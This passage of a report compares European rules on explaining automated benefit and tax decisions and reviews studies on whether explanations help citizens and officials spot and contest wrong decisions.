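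Public pressure has sometimes achieved more than individual requests. CADA had refused to order the national family benefits fund to release its current risk-scoring algorithm, saying this could help people commit fraud. It allowed access only to the variables in models that the fund no longer used. A coalition of organisations then challenged the algorithm before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that the fund published the current source code on 15 January 2026, while the case was still pending. The coalition welcomed the release but argued that it did not fix the discrimination, which it said the fund had recognised in an internal study.

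The Défenseur des droits recommends a right to an explanation for all fully and partly automated decisions, because the published documents are often too technical for the people they concern. It also suggests letting people test an algorithm by changing inputs such as their age. This resembles Huang and Grote's proposal, and would let the mother see how her allowance changes if she removes the partner from her record.

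### Dutch law: choices, data and assumptions

The Dutch General Administrative Law Act has no special article on algorithms. Its ordinary duty to state reasons applies to SVB's automated refusals as it does to an official's decisions. The courts have worked out what this duty means when software supplies part of the reasoning.

The leading case concerned AERIUS, software that calculates how much nitrogen a farm, road or factory would deposit on protected nature areas. Authorities used the result to decide on permits. On 17 May 2017 the Council of State recognised that such software could be a "black box" to the people affected, who could not check how the authority had reached its decision and were therefore at a disadvantage in court. The Council required the responsible ministers to disclose the choices, data and assumptions behind the software fully, in good time and without being asked.

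This standard is especially useful for checking an encoding because it requires choices to be disclosed. In the father's case, the data would include the missing insurance record, and an assumption might be that someone with no entry in the records is not insured. If a programmer had decided that the statute required both residence and employment, that would be a choice. The French list would show the father that the software had tested both conditions, but not necessarily that someone had chosen between two readings of the law.

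The Council of State struck down the nitrogen programme in 2019 because it did not protect nature well enough, but the reasoning about disclosure does not depend on the programme. The Dutch Supreme Court had already adopted that reasoning in August 2018, in a dispute over a home that a municipality had valued for tax purposes using software. Under that ruling, a homeowner must be able to check the choices, data and assumptions behind the valuation.

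It is less clear how much of this SVB would have to put in a letter about child benefit. The people who challenged the nitrogen permits could hire experts to study the software's assumptions, while most parents would want a sentence or two about their own case. SVB could reasonably publish the general choices and assumptions online and put the father's data in his letter, with a link to the online page.

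A Dutch court can annul a decision if the authority gave inadequate reasons for it. But the authority can improve the reasons when it decides on an objection, and the court can uphold the decision despite a defect if the defect probably harmed nobody. A citizen who challenges only the reasons for a refusal might therefore get a better explanation but still be refused.

### German law: when an authority can omit the reasons

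Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows an authority to fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits it and the law leaves no room for discretion or for a judgement that courts would have to respect. Mäntylä and colleagues point out that the section does not restrict authorities to rules written by people, so a system that learns from data could also qualify.

Section 39 requires a written decision to state the main factual and legal grounds. An authority can leave these out if it either issues many similar decisions or uses automatic equipment to issue them, and the circumstances of the individual case do not require reasons. This exception dates from 1976, when making a computer write an individual explanation for each letter was presumably difficult. A system with a good trace can now do this with almost no effort, so the original justification is now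 weak.

The second half of the exception limits it to cases where the recipient does not need reasons. A routine letter that grants everything the applicant asked for hardly needs them, but a refusal normally does, because the recipient has to decide whether to object. An authority that relied on the exception for a refusal would have to argue that this person did not need to know the reasons.

The Administrative Procedure Act does not cover most decisions on taxes and social benefits, which have their own codes. The social code allows full automation unless something about the case calls for an official to handle it. It contains the same exception to the duty to give reasons, but a recipient has a year to demand them in writing. Objections are normally due within one month, so someone who is unsure should ask for reasons immediately.

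When an authority uses automation, both the general act and the social code also require it to consider relevant facts that the person has stated and the automatic procedure would miss. If the father had applied in Germany and mentioned his new job in a free-text box, the authority could not ignore the job just because the software read only the insurance records. If it did, a trace would help him prove the mistake, since it would contain no step that dealt with the job.

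In Germany, people rarely win a case because an authority failed to give reasons. The authority can supply them during the court proceedings, as long as the court is still examining the facts. But if someone missed the deadline for objecting because the decision letter lacked the required reasons, the law treats the delay as not their fault. This protects people who could not have known there was something to object to.

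### Finland and Spain: opening the rules to inspection

Finland introduced general rules on automated decisions in 2023, after its parliamentary ombudsman and the parliament's constitutional law committee had criticised existing practice. Mäntylä and colleagues describe two main restrictions. First, an authority can automate a decision only if the case needs no individual consideration or an official has already given it that consideration. Second, the system must be rule-based, although machine-learning models can still assist officials.

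The authority must document the rules clearly and fully enough to prove that they are lawful. It must also record how it ensured that the system does not discriminate unlawfully. This comes close to requiring a legal justification for the encoding. If Finland's social insurance institution left out an exception when encoding a benefit, a reviewer could find the gap by comparing the documented rules with the statute, without reading any code.

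The documentation is mainly for supervision. A Finnish authority must state the facts and legal provisions behind a decision in the decision itself, but its duty to document the rules does not require it to send them to each recipient.

Finland also holds named people responsible. The Finnish constitution makes each civil servant individually liable for what they do in office, which is difficult to apply when no official has handled a case. The tax administration's solution was to hold only the "owner" of each automated process responsible, but the ombudsman objected. Authorities must now document who prepares, approves and checks the system, and employees who are not civil servants can face the same criminal liability for these tasks. This gives the people who write and test the rules a strong reason to be careful, but it does not directly help someone who has received a wrong decision.

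Mäntylä and colleagues also report a concern about the first restriction. Someone has to decide which cases need no individual consideration, and the people who select and phrase the rules may build discretion into them without noticing.

In Spain, the most important development came from a request for the source code of BOSCO, a government program that electricity suppliers use to find out whether a customer qualifies for a discount for vulnerable households. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for transparency, had concluded that the program was rejecting eligible people, and it wanted to check the code. The transparency council released technical documents but not the code, and two courts also refused access to it, citing intellectual property and security.

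On 11 September 2025 the Spanish Supreme Court ruled in Civio's favour. It held that neither intellectual property nor security justified a complete refusal to release the program's code in this case. The court gave particular weight to the program's effect on people's social rights, and to outsiders' need for the code to check whether the program applies the rules it is supposed to.

BOSCO illustrates why such access is useful. A customer who knows only about their own refusal is unlikely to discover that the program mishandles a whole category of households. An organisation that hears from many customers can notice the pattern and look for the cause in the code.

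The ruling cannot help anyone who has only a few weeks to decide whether to object, because access requires a request and, in this case, took years of litigation. It also does not change any past refusal, so customers who learned from Civio's work that the program had misjudged their case would still have to challenge the result themselves.

### One standard for officials and software

In *What's in the Box?*, Olsen and colleagues compare Danish, German, French, British and EU law and argue that the ordinary duty to give reasons might be enough, which would make special rules for software unnecessary. In their example, a Danish parent asks for compensation for earnings lost while caring for a sick child, and the municipality refuses because it does not consider the illness serious under the statute. The municipality has to tell the parent which provision it applied, which facts about the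 illness mattered and why they fall outside the legal category.

Nobody expects the municipality to describe what happened in the caseworker's brain, and Olsen and colleagues conclude that it should not have to describe a model's mathematics either. Even an accurate description of the mathematics could fail to connect the facts of the case to the law, and the parent needs that connection to challenge the refusal.

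Supporters of applying one standard of explanation to human and automated decisions argue that it keeps the authority fully responsible for its decisions, however it makes them, and lets people question them in ordinary language. The amount of explanation depends on how seriously the decision affects someone and how much discretion the authority had, not on the technology it used. They add that a single standard keeps legislators from lowering the requirement to what existing software can deliver.

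This works well for many errors, including some errors in an encoding. Suppose the father's letter says that he lives in the Netherlands but was not employed, and that both conditions are necessary, and cites the article for this rule. A lawyer who looked up the article would see that either condition is enough. The lawyer would find the mistake in the same way if a human official had misread the statute and written the same letter.

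The standard works less well when the software omits a rule, as the French simulator did with the exception for overseas families with one child. If the real payment system had the same gap, a letter that cited only the income cap would probably satisfy the duty, since the authority could not be expected to mention an exception it did not know about. An official could also overlook the exception, but that would affect only that official's cases, while the software would refuse every such family until someone compared its rules with the law.

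The comparison with a caseworker's brain is therefore misleading for rule-based systems. An encoding is more like a written instruction that every caseworker in the country has to follow. People can read such an instruction, and they have good reason to ask for it if it determines thousands of decisions. Olsen and colleagues accept that a description of an algorithm can reveal the legal reasoning if someone has explicitly coded that reasoning into it. But they assume that an authority decides a case when it issues the decision, and set aside whether it already decides future cases when someone writes the code. That assumption is crucial for errors in an encoding, because the programmer's reading of the law settles all later cases.

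Their proposed "administrative Turing test" would catch some of these errors. An official and a program each draft a decision on the same case, so the official's draft acts as a check on the program's, much like a second implementation of the law. A senior official then chooses the better draft without knowing which one the program wrote. If the case involved a high-earning overseas family with one child, an official who knew the exception would grant the benefit and the program would refuse it, and the senior official would have to find out why the drafts differed.

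Olsen and colleagues designed their method for models that learn from past decisions and prepare drafts. It can reveal a missing exception only if the sample includes a suitable case and the human drafter knows the law better than the program. An authority like SVB, which leaves most child benefit decisions to software, could apply the method to a random sample of cases and deliberately add unusual households.

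The same standard seems right for all decision letters, since a person who is refused needs the same information whether an official or a program made the decision. Authorities should have a separate duty to let outsiders inspect the rules they apply. Several national rules already go some way toward this, including the Dutch requirement to disclose choices, the French duty to publish the rules of the main algorithms, and the Spanish judgment on source code.

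### The five countries compared

The table covers the rules most relevant to someone who has received a decision on a benefit, tax or permit.

| Country | What the authority must disclose | Automatically or on request | Rule-based systems and partly automated decisions | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | A notice that it used an algorithm, four items about the individual decision, the rules of its main algorithms, and source code | Notice and general rules automatically, the four items and source code on request | Covers both | A fully automated decision without the notice is void. Courts rarely annul other decisions for this, and failure to publish the rules carries no penalty |
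| Netherlands | Reasons, and the choices, data and assumptions behind the software | Automatically | Covers both | A court can annul the decision, but the authority can repair the reasons and the court can overlook a harmless defect |
| Germany | The main factual and legal grounds, with an exception for some automated decisions | Automatically. If a benefits authority used the exception, on request within a year | The duty to give reasons covers both. Section 35a covers only full automation | The authority can supply reasons during court proceedings, and the law excuses a deadline missed because of their absence |
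| Finland | Reasons. The authority must also document its rules so that it can prove they are lawful | Reasons automatically, with no duty to send the documentation to each recipient | The duty to give reasons covers both. The 2023 rules allow full automation only with rule-based systems | The people responsible for the system can face criminal liability |
| Spain | Reasons for decisions that restrict rights and, since the BOSCO judgment, source code where no stronger interest prevents it | Reasons automatically, source code on request | Covers both. BOSCO is a rule-based system that informs electricity suppliers | A court can order the release of the code. Missing reasons make a decision voidable if they left the person unable to defend their interests |

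## Whether explanations help citizens decide to object

The laws in the previous two sections are based on the assumption that people who understand a decision can better judge whether to contest it. Steketee and colleagues assume the same about traces. To test this assumption, researchers need to count how many wrong decisions people contest and how many correct ones.

### A measure of well-aimed objections

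Suppose an authority refuses 1,000 applications, and 100 of these refusals are wrong. If it sends no explanation, people contest 30 of the wrong refusals and 90 of the correct ones. The authority then tries two different explanations, A and B. (All these figures are invented.)

| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals contested, out of 100 | 30 | 15 | 60 |
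| Correct refusals contested, out of 900 | 90 | 45 | 60 |
| Total objections | 120 | 60 | 120 |
| Share of objections that are warranted | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Wrong refusals that nobody contests | 70 | 85 | 40 |

Explanation A halves the number of objections, but it discourages people with good grounds as much as everyone else, so 15 more wrong refusals go unchallenged. Explanation B leaves the total at 120 but raises the share of warranted objections from a quarter to half, so twice as many people with a wrong refusal contest it. An authority that counted only objections would consider A a success and conclude that B had no effect.

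Without an explanation, people are three times as likely to contest a wrong refusal as a correct one (30 per cent against 10). Explanation A leaves this ratio at three (15 per cent against 5), while explanation B raises it to nine (60 per cent against 6.7).

The share of objections that are warranted can also be misleading. If a letter frightened almost everyone out of objecting, and people contested only 10 wrong refusals and 5 correct ones, two thirds of the objections would be warranted, but 90 wrong refusals would stand. Measuring how well people target their objections therefore requires both the share of wrong decisions they contest and the share of correct decisions they contest. The first share matters more, because a failed objection takes some time and effort, while an uncontested wrong refusal can leave a family without its benefit.

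Authorities' ordinary statistics show how many objections succeeded, but not how many people with a wrong decision never objected. To find out, an authority could send different letters to randomly chosen groups and ask independent experts to re-examine every decision, including the uncontested ones. If one refusal in ten is wrong, the experts would have to re-examine about 1,000 refusals in each group to find 100 wrong ones. An experiment with fictional cases would be much cheaper, because the researchers could plant the errors themselves.

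There seems to be no published study in which citizens had to tell wrong administrative decisions from correct ones with and without a reasoning trace. Researchers have instead measured how fair people find a decision, asked what people would need to contest one, or tested explanations on other kinds of problems.

### Explanations and perceived fairness

The largest of these studies, *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024), had 4,250 participants in Germany, who each read about three public decisions. The decisions concerned an asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother who wanted a place in a bilingual daycare centre for her daughter, and a student applying for a master's degree. Some participants read that a human had decided, and others read that the decision was fully automated.

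Each letter had five versions. The table shows what each one told the mother about her refusal and how much it raised the fairness rating compared with a letter without reasons. Participants rated fairness from 1 to 7, and the figures combine all three decisions.

| Version | What the letter told the mother | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | Only that she did not get a place | – | – |
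| Empty reason | The authority followed the "applicable regulations" | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General rule | Places depend on the capacity of the chosen centres | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| Counterfactual | The general rule, and that she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Causal | The general rule, and that the chosen centres had no free place | +0.82 | +1.22 |

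Participants rated human decisions as fairer than automated ones overall. The gap was more than 0.47 points in the first three versions, but only about 0.2 with a counterfactual or causal reason. This finding is useful to an authority concerned about whether people will accept automated decisions.

The study cannot show whether the letters would help people object to wrong decisions rather than correct ones, because participants could not tell whether a decision was wrong. If an official had overlooked a free place at one of the centres, the causal letter would have been identical, and participants would presumably have found it just as fair.

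More worryingly, participants rated decisions as fairer when the letter gave the empty reason, which mentioned "applicable regulations" without saying what they were. When a human had decided on the university application, participants rated letters with individual reasons no fairer than letters with this empty sentence. An authority that chose its letters by perceived fairness could therefore improve its ratings without telling people anything they could check. If people who feel fairly treated object less often, which Henning and Langenbach did not test, the empty sentence would work like explanation A.

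*From Explaining to Engaging* (Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues, 2025) tested whether interactive explanations improve people's views of a decision. The researchers surveyed 562 people online about an AI system that decides child welfare cases. One group saw a fixed explanation, another could reorder the factors in the decision, and a third could ask questions. Interactivity had no significant effect on perceived fairness or on people's willingness to adopt the system. The content of the explanation and people's existing attitudes to AI mattered more.

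The survey did not measure whether letting people question a decision or test it with different facts helps them find errors, so this result is not enough to reject the practice. Suppose the woman whose income the official mistyped asks where the figure of 1,610 euros came from and discovers the mistake. She would have good reason to rate the decision as less fair, even though the explanation had helped her. When a decision is wrong, a better explanation could lower its fairness rating.

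In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Yurrita and Balayn (2023) criticize most studies for treating explanations as ends in themselves. They want researchers to study how explanations affect perceived fairness together with people's right to contest a decision.

### What people say they need

In interviews, people say explanations help them decide whether or not to object. Participants in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) saw an explanation as the basis for an appeal, but one added that it might also show "that there is no reason for you to appeal". If explanations worked as these people expect, they would have the same effect as explanation B.

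Policy makers seem to share this expectation. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), which analyses policy submissions from Australia, reports that the submissions treat an explanation as a necessary step before contesting a decision. None describes in detail how a person would then request a review, for example online or by letter.

In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked more specific questions in interviews with 21 people who had rented out their homes for short stays, most of them in the Netherlands or Spain. Each received a fictional letter that appeared to come from their own city. The letter said they had illegally rented out their home to tourists, could face a penalty of up to 21,750 euros, and had six weeks to object by phone.

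The participants then saw an information sheet about an AI system that estimates the risk of illegal renting. The researchers based it on a system that Amsterdam had designed but not yet used. The sheet explained the result with a list of scores, such as +3.87 for the street code and +0.63 for the floor area.

The participants did not find these scores useful. One wanted to know what he had actually done wrong and said, "Don't give me these numbers." All of them wanted to know first why the system had picked them out, because the answer would tell them which of three situations they were in:

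- **They had broken the rules.** They would accept the warning if the city gave its reasons and showed them evidence.
- **They had rented out their home with a licence.** They could show the city the licence.
- **They had not rented out their home at all.** This would be the hardest to prove, and only here did some participants begin to question the AI system itself.

Many also wanted to see the underlying policy, to check whether they had broken it. An explanation like this invented one would help in all three situations: "An inspector found paying guests at your address on 3 June, and our register shows no licence for it." Someone with a licence would see that it was missing from the register, and someone who had never had guests would know to dispute the inspector's report. A rule-based trace could easily supply the part about the register, but the inspector's finding would have to come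 from the case file.

The amount of technical detail people wanted depended on how much they knew about AI. Those who knew little were mostly uninterested in how the system worked, because they were not sure how to use the information. People with experience of fairness in AI wanted to know how the developers had built the system, since they could use this in an objection. Almost everyone wanted the explanation to be short and clear. One participant suggested a diagram of the case, with details at the end for those who wanted them. A short letter with the full trace attached would fit this advice.

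Participants also wanted things an explanation cannot provide. They preferred to talk to a human reviewer who would listen, and many wanted help from an independent person with legal and technical knowledge. Some thought challenging the system itself would be more realistic if several people who had received the same letter acted together. They generally felt that correcting the system's mistakes was not their responsibility, and a few wanted compensation for their time.

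Support matters because a person has to notice an error and then act on it. In the example of 1,000 refusals, 30 of the 100 people with a wrong refusal object when there is no explanation. Suppose that 50 of them notice the error and 60 per cent of those object:

100 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 30

If an explanation raises the number of people who notice the error to 80 but changes nothing else, 48 people object. To match the 60 who object under explanation B, 75 per cent of those who notice would have to object. That might take a simpler procedure or free advice as well as a better letter.

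The interviews have two important limits. Participants described what they would do about a fictional letter, and they might react differently to a real threat of a 21,750 euro penalty. They also saw an explanation of a learned model, not a rule-based trace, which would probably come closer to the concrete reason they wanted.

### Legal experts on wrong refusals

*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which nine legal experts completed a questionnaire about a fictional bank that used a learned model to refuse loans. The researchers also held six follow-up interviews. In the questionnaire, each expert saw explanations for two refused customers, one whom the model had correctly classed as high-risk and one whom it had misjudged.

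Each expert saw three of four kinds of explanation for both customers. Two showed how much each factor had contributed, one in general and the other for that customer. A third gave examples of different data that would have led to approval, and the fourth gave one rule for the refusal and one for approval.

The experts' answers about the two customers barely differed. They generally found the explanations hard to understand and unsuitable for contesting a decision. They were somewhat more positive about the examples of different data, which a small majority considered suitable for this. One expert pointed out that these examples let customers check whether the bank had entered their data correctly. Another thought customers could contest a decision even without understanding the explanation.

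This doesn't show that legal experts cannot recognise a wrong decision. The researchers asked them to assess the explanations as the bank's legal adviser would. The explanations could also hardly reveal this kind of mistake. The model had wrongly predicted that a customer was a high risk, but nothing suggests that the customer's data were wrong.

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue that the usual explanations of learned models give people only weak grounds for overturning a decision. For example, an applicant might learn that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. This seems absurd and suggests that the model makes mistakes about people like her, but it does not prove that the model was wrong in her case.

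They consider three other kinds of evidence stronger:

- **Wrong data:** the decision-maker used incorrect information, and correcting it would change the result.
- **Overlooked evidence:** the decision-maker did not consider a fact that would have outweighed the others.
- **Conflicting models:** another model with equally good support would have reached a different result for the same person.

Wrong data and overlooked evidence are just as relevant to rule-based systems. For example, a job was missing from the father's insurance records. In these systems, the closest equivalent to conflicting models is a second encoding of the same statute that gives a different result.

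### Explaining a rule and defending it

A person may understand exactly how a rule led to a refusal and still want to know why the rule exists. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 14 experts in AI regulation and design about a model that the French family benefits fund uses to predict fraud. The experts advised a fictional benefit recipient whom the model had flagged, and also the agency that used the model.

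The study distinguishes descriptive explanations, which show how a system works, from normative ones, which show why its use or result is right. It also distinguishes individual from collective challenges, and courts from other channels such as complaints. The experts stressed that explanations and ways to contest a decision are ineffective if the policy behind the system is flawed. The parents in the Dutch childcare benefits affair faced this problem before 2019, when even a perfect explanation would only have traced the decision to the all-or-nothing rule.

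Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that explanations for the people affected should also include justifications, meaning the norms and values that guide a system. They expect justifications to help people decide whether to accept a decision and, if not, how to challenge it.

To use invented wording for the father's case, an explanation would be "we found no insurance record for you", and a justification might be "we pay child benefit only to people insured here, so that two countries do not pay for the same child". The justification would help him if he wanted to complain to a member of parliament that the rule was unfair, but it would not help him discover that his job is missing from the records. If the rule seemed sensible to him, he might even accept a refusal that was wrong under it.

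Kolářová and Schmude present no new data but cite a project in which local people helped design a system for distributing donated food. Participants became more willing to accept decisions that favoured someone else because they could choose which values the system should put first. Greater acceptance is good if the decisions are correct, but when they may be wrong, it could also mean fewer warranted objections. Kolářová and Schmude add that institutions, not the people affected, should be responsible for ensuring that decisions are correct.

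### The closest experiment

The experiment by Palod and colleagues, described earlier, comes closest to measuring whether explanations help people decide when to object. Each participant judged whether an AI's answers to eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam were correct, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement, which gave them a reason to be careful.

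Doubting an answer in this experiment is roughly like objecting to a decision. The published results imply the following rates:

| What participants saw | Wrong answers they doubted | Correct answers they doubted |
|---|---|---|
| Only the answer | 47% | 39% |
| The model's written reasoning | 45% | 24% |
| An argument for the answer | 42% | 25% |
| Arguments for and against | 53% | 32% |

The written reasoning made people doubt fewer correct answers but hardly changed how often they doubted wrong ones, which is an improvement by the measure used here. Arguments for and against led people to doubt more of the wrong answers as well as fewer of the correct ones.

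If people contested the 1,000 refusals at these rates, the results would be:

| What people saw | Wrong refusals contested | Correct refusals contested | Share warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the refusal | 47 | 351 | 12% |
| The written reasoning | 45 | 216 | 17% |
| Arguments for and against | 53 | 288 | 16% |

If citizens were shown the written reasoning, the authority would receive fewer objections, and a slightly higher share of them would be warranted. Showing the arguments for and against would lead to eight more warranted objections, which seems worth the extra work. But each group had only 25 people, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

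The experiment also differed from administrative decisions in important ways. Most participants could not solve the exam problems, while a person who applies for tax remission knows what she earns. The reasoning came from a language model rather than a rule-based system, and no participant stood to lose a benefit.

Some evidence suggests that a rule-based trace would be easier to read. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) compared four kinds of trace, with 25 people rating each. People rated verifiably correct traces as easier to follow than a language model's reasoning. The study did not test whether people could find errors in the traces.

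Readers may also need information from outside the trace to check it. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who checked a language model's reasoning often found it too long and repetitive. They relied on web searches and their own knowledge to verify the steps. A person checking a benefit decision would similarly need payslips or a copy of the statute.

### When an explanation discourages a warranted objection

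A clear and confident letter could persuade someone to accept a wrong decision. Palod and colleagues found some signs of this. People who saw only an argument for the answer doubted slightly fewer wrong answers than people who saw no explanation. They also rated these one-sided arguments as helpful in 83 per cent of cases, compared with 57 per cent for the model's written reasoning.

When people found the written reasoning helpful, they accepted 87 per cent of the answers, and 44 per cent of those they accepted were wrong. When they did not find it helpful, they accepted 36 per cent and judged more accurately. As in the experiment with graphs, what people say they find helpful is therefore a poor guide to which format an authority should choose.

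*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that people often trusted flawed reasoning if they agreed with the answer. They also rarely noticed when a step was missing, perhaps because they filled the gap themselves without realising it. A decision letter that leaves out an exception could mislead its reader in the same way.

Explanations by phone carry a similar risk. A call can correct a simple mistake in minutes, but it can also lead someone to give up. Many municipalities promote an informal approach in which an official phones people as soon as possible after they object, according to a study by Hogeschool van Amsterdam, a Dutch university of applied sciences. Members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, asked the government how many people had withdrawn tax objections by phone in 2015 and 2016. Such a figure includes both people who learned that they were mistaken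 and people who were right but gave in, and the only way to tell them apart is to re-examine the withdrawn cases.

The danger may be limited, because most people who receive a refusal disagree with it from the start. If readers are less critical when they agree with a decision, these people may read more carefully, though this has not been shown for benefit decisions.

People who already know the relevant facts are also harder to mislead. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants who said they knew the solution judged 62 to 80 per cent of the answers correctly, depending on the explanation they saw. Those who said they could not solve the problem judged 47 to 59 per cent correctly.

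Earlier research is mixed on whether explanations make people more critical. Schmude and colleagues describe one study in which explanations made people feel better informed but did not lead them to question the decision-making process as a whole. In another, counterfactual explanations revealed inconsistencies in the system, which led people to challenge it. The content of the explanations may account for the difference. "You would have received the loan if you were a woman" gives a reader something to object to, while a general description of the process may not.

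The danger therefore probably depends on the kind of error. It is small for the woman with the mistyped income, who can compare the letter with her payslip. But if the software wrongly requires both residence and employment, or SVB puts the father's circumstances in the wrong legal category, a confidently worded sentence that cites the statute could easily convince him that he has no case.

An authority could reduce this danger by borrowing the idea of arguments for and against. After giving its reasons, it could state what would make the decision wrong: "If you were working in the Netherlands in March, this decision may be wrong. Please send us your contract or a payslip." People who had a job would then know what to send, and the rest would learn that this ground does not apply to them. For errors of law, the authority could list the conditions it applied, cite the article for each, and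 include where to get free legal advice.

It might also help to let people test the decision with different facts, as Huang and Grote suggest. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) proposes a right to do this for decisions on jobs, credit and housing. In its example, a lender refuses a woman credit, citing her short credit history and high debts. This satisfies the duty to explain but may not help her contest the refusal. The proposal is based on procedural fairness and does not claim to show that such tests lead to better outcomes.

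An authority could test which of these changes works before sending new letters to everyone. It could give volunteers fictional case files, including the payslips and other documents a real applicant would have, and plant errors of fact, category and law in some of the decisions. Some volunteers would receive the current letter, some the new one, and some the new one with a trace attached. The authority would count how many correct and wrong decisions each group wanted to contest, with separate counts for each kind of error. A letter that helps people notice a wrong income figure may not help someone whose case depends on a misread statute.

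## Whether explanations help civil servants find errors

A citizen who spots an error still has to convince an official. If nobody objects, an official may be the only person who could find an error. Officials can use a trace when they decide a case, when they answer a citizen's question about it, and when they reconsider it after an objection.

### What each task requires of the record

An official deciding a case needs to see which facts are known, which are missing, and which actions the rules allow at that point. In the remission example, the official should see that the applicant's age is still unknown before sending a refusal.

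When a citizen calls with a question, the person who answers may not have handled the case. One participant in Verheijen's interviews wanted records that a colleague new to the case could follow, including what officials had done and why. Such a record needs to give the source and date of each fact, and the reason for any step that broke a rule.

To reconsider a decision, an official also needs the rules that applied when it was made. Suppose Amsterdam refused the woman's request in March because her recorded income of 1,610 euros was above the limit of 1,574. She later proves that she earned 1,590, but by then the city has raised the limit to 1,600 (an invented figure). She was still 16 euros over the March limit but would qualify under the new one. Which rules should govern the new decision is a legal question, but an official who sees only the new limit cannot tell whether the refusal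 was correct.

The case management tool starts every new case with the current version of the rules. Steketee and colleagues describe an objection as a request for a decision related to a previous case. If an authority opened the objection as a new case, the tool would apply the limit of 1,600 unless someone chose the old version. The official would also need the state as it stood in March, because the latest state will show 1,590 once someone has corrected the income.

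All this depends on the authority keeping the record. Most of Verheijen's participants were not sure how long their organisations stored information from closed cases, or who could see it.

### What officials asked for

Verheijen interviewed seven people from four organisations. Five already knew eFLINT to some degree, so they may have been more open to such a tool than most officials.

Almost all participants wanted links to the relevant legal sources. They also wanted to see the status of each case, approaching deadlines, the actions taken so far and the basis for each, and any violations. One participant said colleagues made mistakes and finished cases late because they did not know the relevant norms well enough. A link to the statute would probably help these colleagues more than a list of steps.

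According to Steketee and colleagues, participants also wanted to know whether information came from the organisation itself, an outside party or the client. Knowing this would help an official investigate a disputed fact. If a colleague typed the woman's income from a payslip, the official can look at the payslip again. If the figure came from a register, the official should check which month it covers.

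### Testing the prototype

Verheijen then designed an interface, and someone else built a prototype of it, with an income allowance from the municipality of Utrecht as the example case. Before testing it with users, Verheijen worked through the tasks step by step, asking whether users would know what to do, find the right button and understand from the feedback whether they had succeeded. From this walkthrough, Verheijen predicted two problems that matter for finding errors. A warning sign marked violations without explaining them, and users might not notice that changing a fact also changed which actions the rules allowed.

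Six of the seven participants tested the prototype while thinking aloud. The first test showed that the prototype was too unfinished to be useful, so Verheijen postponed the other tests. The first participant later repeated the test on a newer version.

| Task | What happened |
|---|---|
| Create a case for a single parent aged 30 who lives in Utrecht | Some users had trouble finding the field for the client's name. One answered "unknown" to a question about registration, and the model then allowed no action |
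| Check whether a violation has occurred in an existing case | Users saw the warning sign but were not sure that it answered the question |
| Change the first case so that no child lives at home | Everyone succeeded, but some did not notice that the permitted actions had changed |
| Carry out the action in the case with the nearest deadline | Everyone succeeded |

The user who answered "unknown" had noticed that living in Utrecht is not the same as being registered there. Such care prevents officials from putting facts in the wrong legal category, and the "unknown" option let the user record the doubt.

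The third task resembles what an official does after an objection. If the official corrects the woman's income from 1,610 to 1,510 euros, the approval button changes from red to dark blue. An official who overlooks the new color could save the correction and leave the refusal in place. A message such as "The rules now allow you to grant this request" would make the change much harder to miss.

Verheijen's design would have explained why an action was not allowed and required a reason from anyone who carried it out anyway, but the prototype left out both features. The tests therefore could not show whether explanations help officials understand violations, and no participant had to find a wrong decision. Most participants said they wanted more information about the legal sources and the model's reasoning. They all considered the prototype a step in the right direction, but only a few saw a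 use for it in their own work in its current form.

### Officials who have to explain a prediction

*Explaining It Your Way* (Weitz, Schlagowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a one-day workshop with five consultants from Estonia's unemployment insurance fund. The consultants use OTT, a machine-learning model that predicts whether an unemployed person will find a job within 180 days. OTT shows which factors influenced the prediction, but the consultants found the factors hard to interpret and rarely used them when talking to clients. One said that presenting a prediction without being able to explain it would make a bad impression.

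The consultants designed paper prototypes of a better interface. They wanted short explanations that appeared only when they clicked on a factor. They preferred written explanations because they already saw plenty of graphics and could copy text into a client's action plan. They also wanted suggestions for the client and a way to enter information the system had missed.

One explanation the consultants proposed was that a client in a rural area without a driving licence would struggle to find work because few workplaces were within reach. This is plausible and easy to pass on, but OTT finds statistical patterns and may have no information about nearby workplaces. Their other version, that people in rural areas without a licence are statistically less likely to find work, is closer to what such a model can support.

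For the thesis *Elucidating a ‘black-box’ transcends explaining the algorithm* (TU Delft and Wageningen University), Rajiv (2023) interviewed five managers, seven data scientists and four domain experts at the Dutch transport inspectorate and immigration service, and observed two meetings and a domain expert's working day. The three groups needed different explanations. Many of the AI systems the organisations developed were never used, and some of the obstacles were organisational, so explaining the algorithm better would not have removed them. All four domain experts worked for the same body, so their views are less representative than those of the other two groups.

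### How often people follow wrong advice

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, measured how wrong advice affects people who know the field. They recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply for benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's food assistance rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers chose in advance which suggestions would be wrong, varying the chatbot's accuracy from 53 to 100 per cent.

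The table shows the share of correct answers on the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |
| All | 38% | 72.9% | 18.5% |

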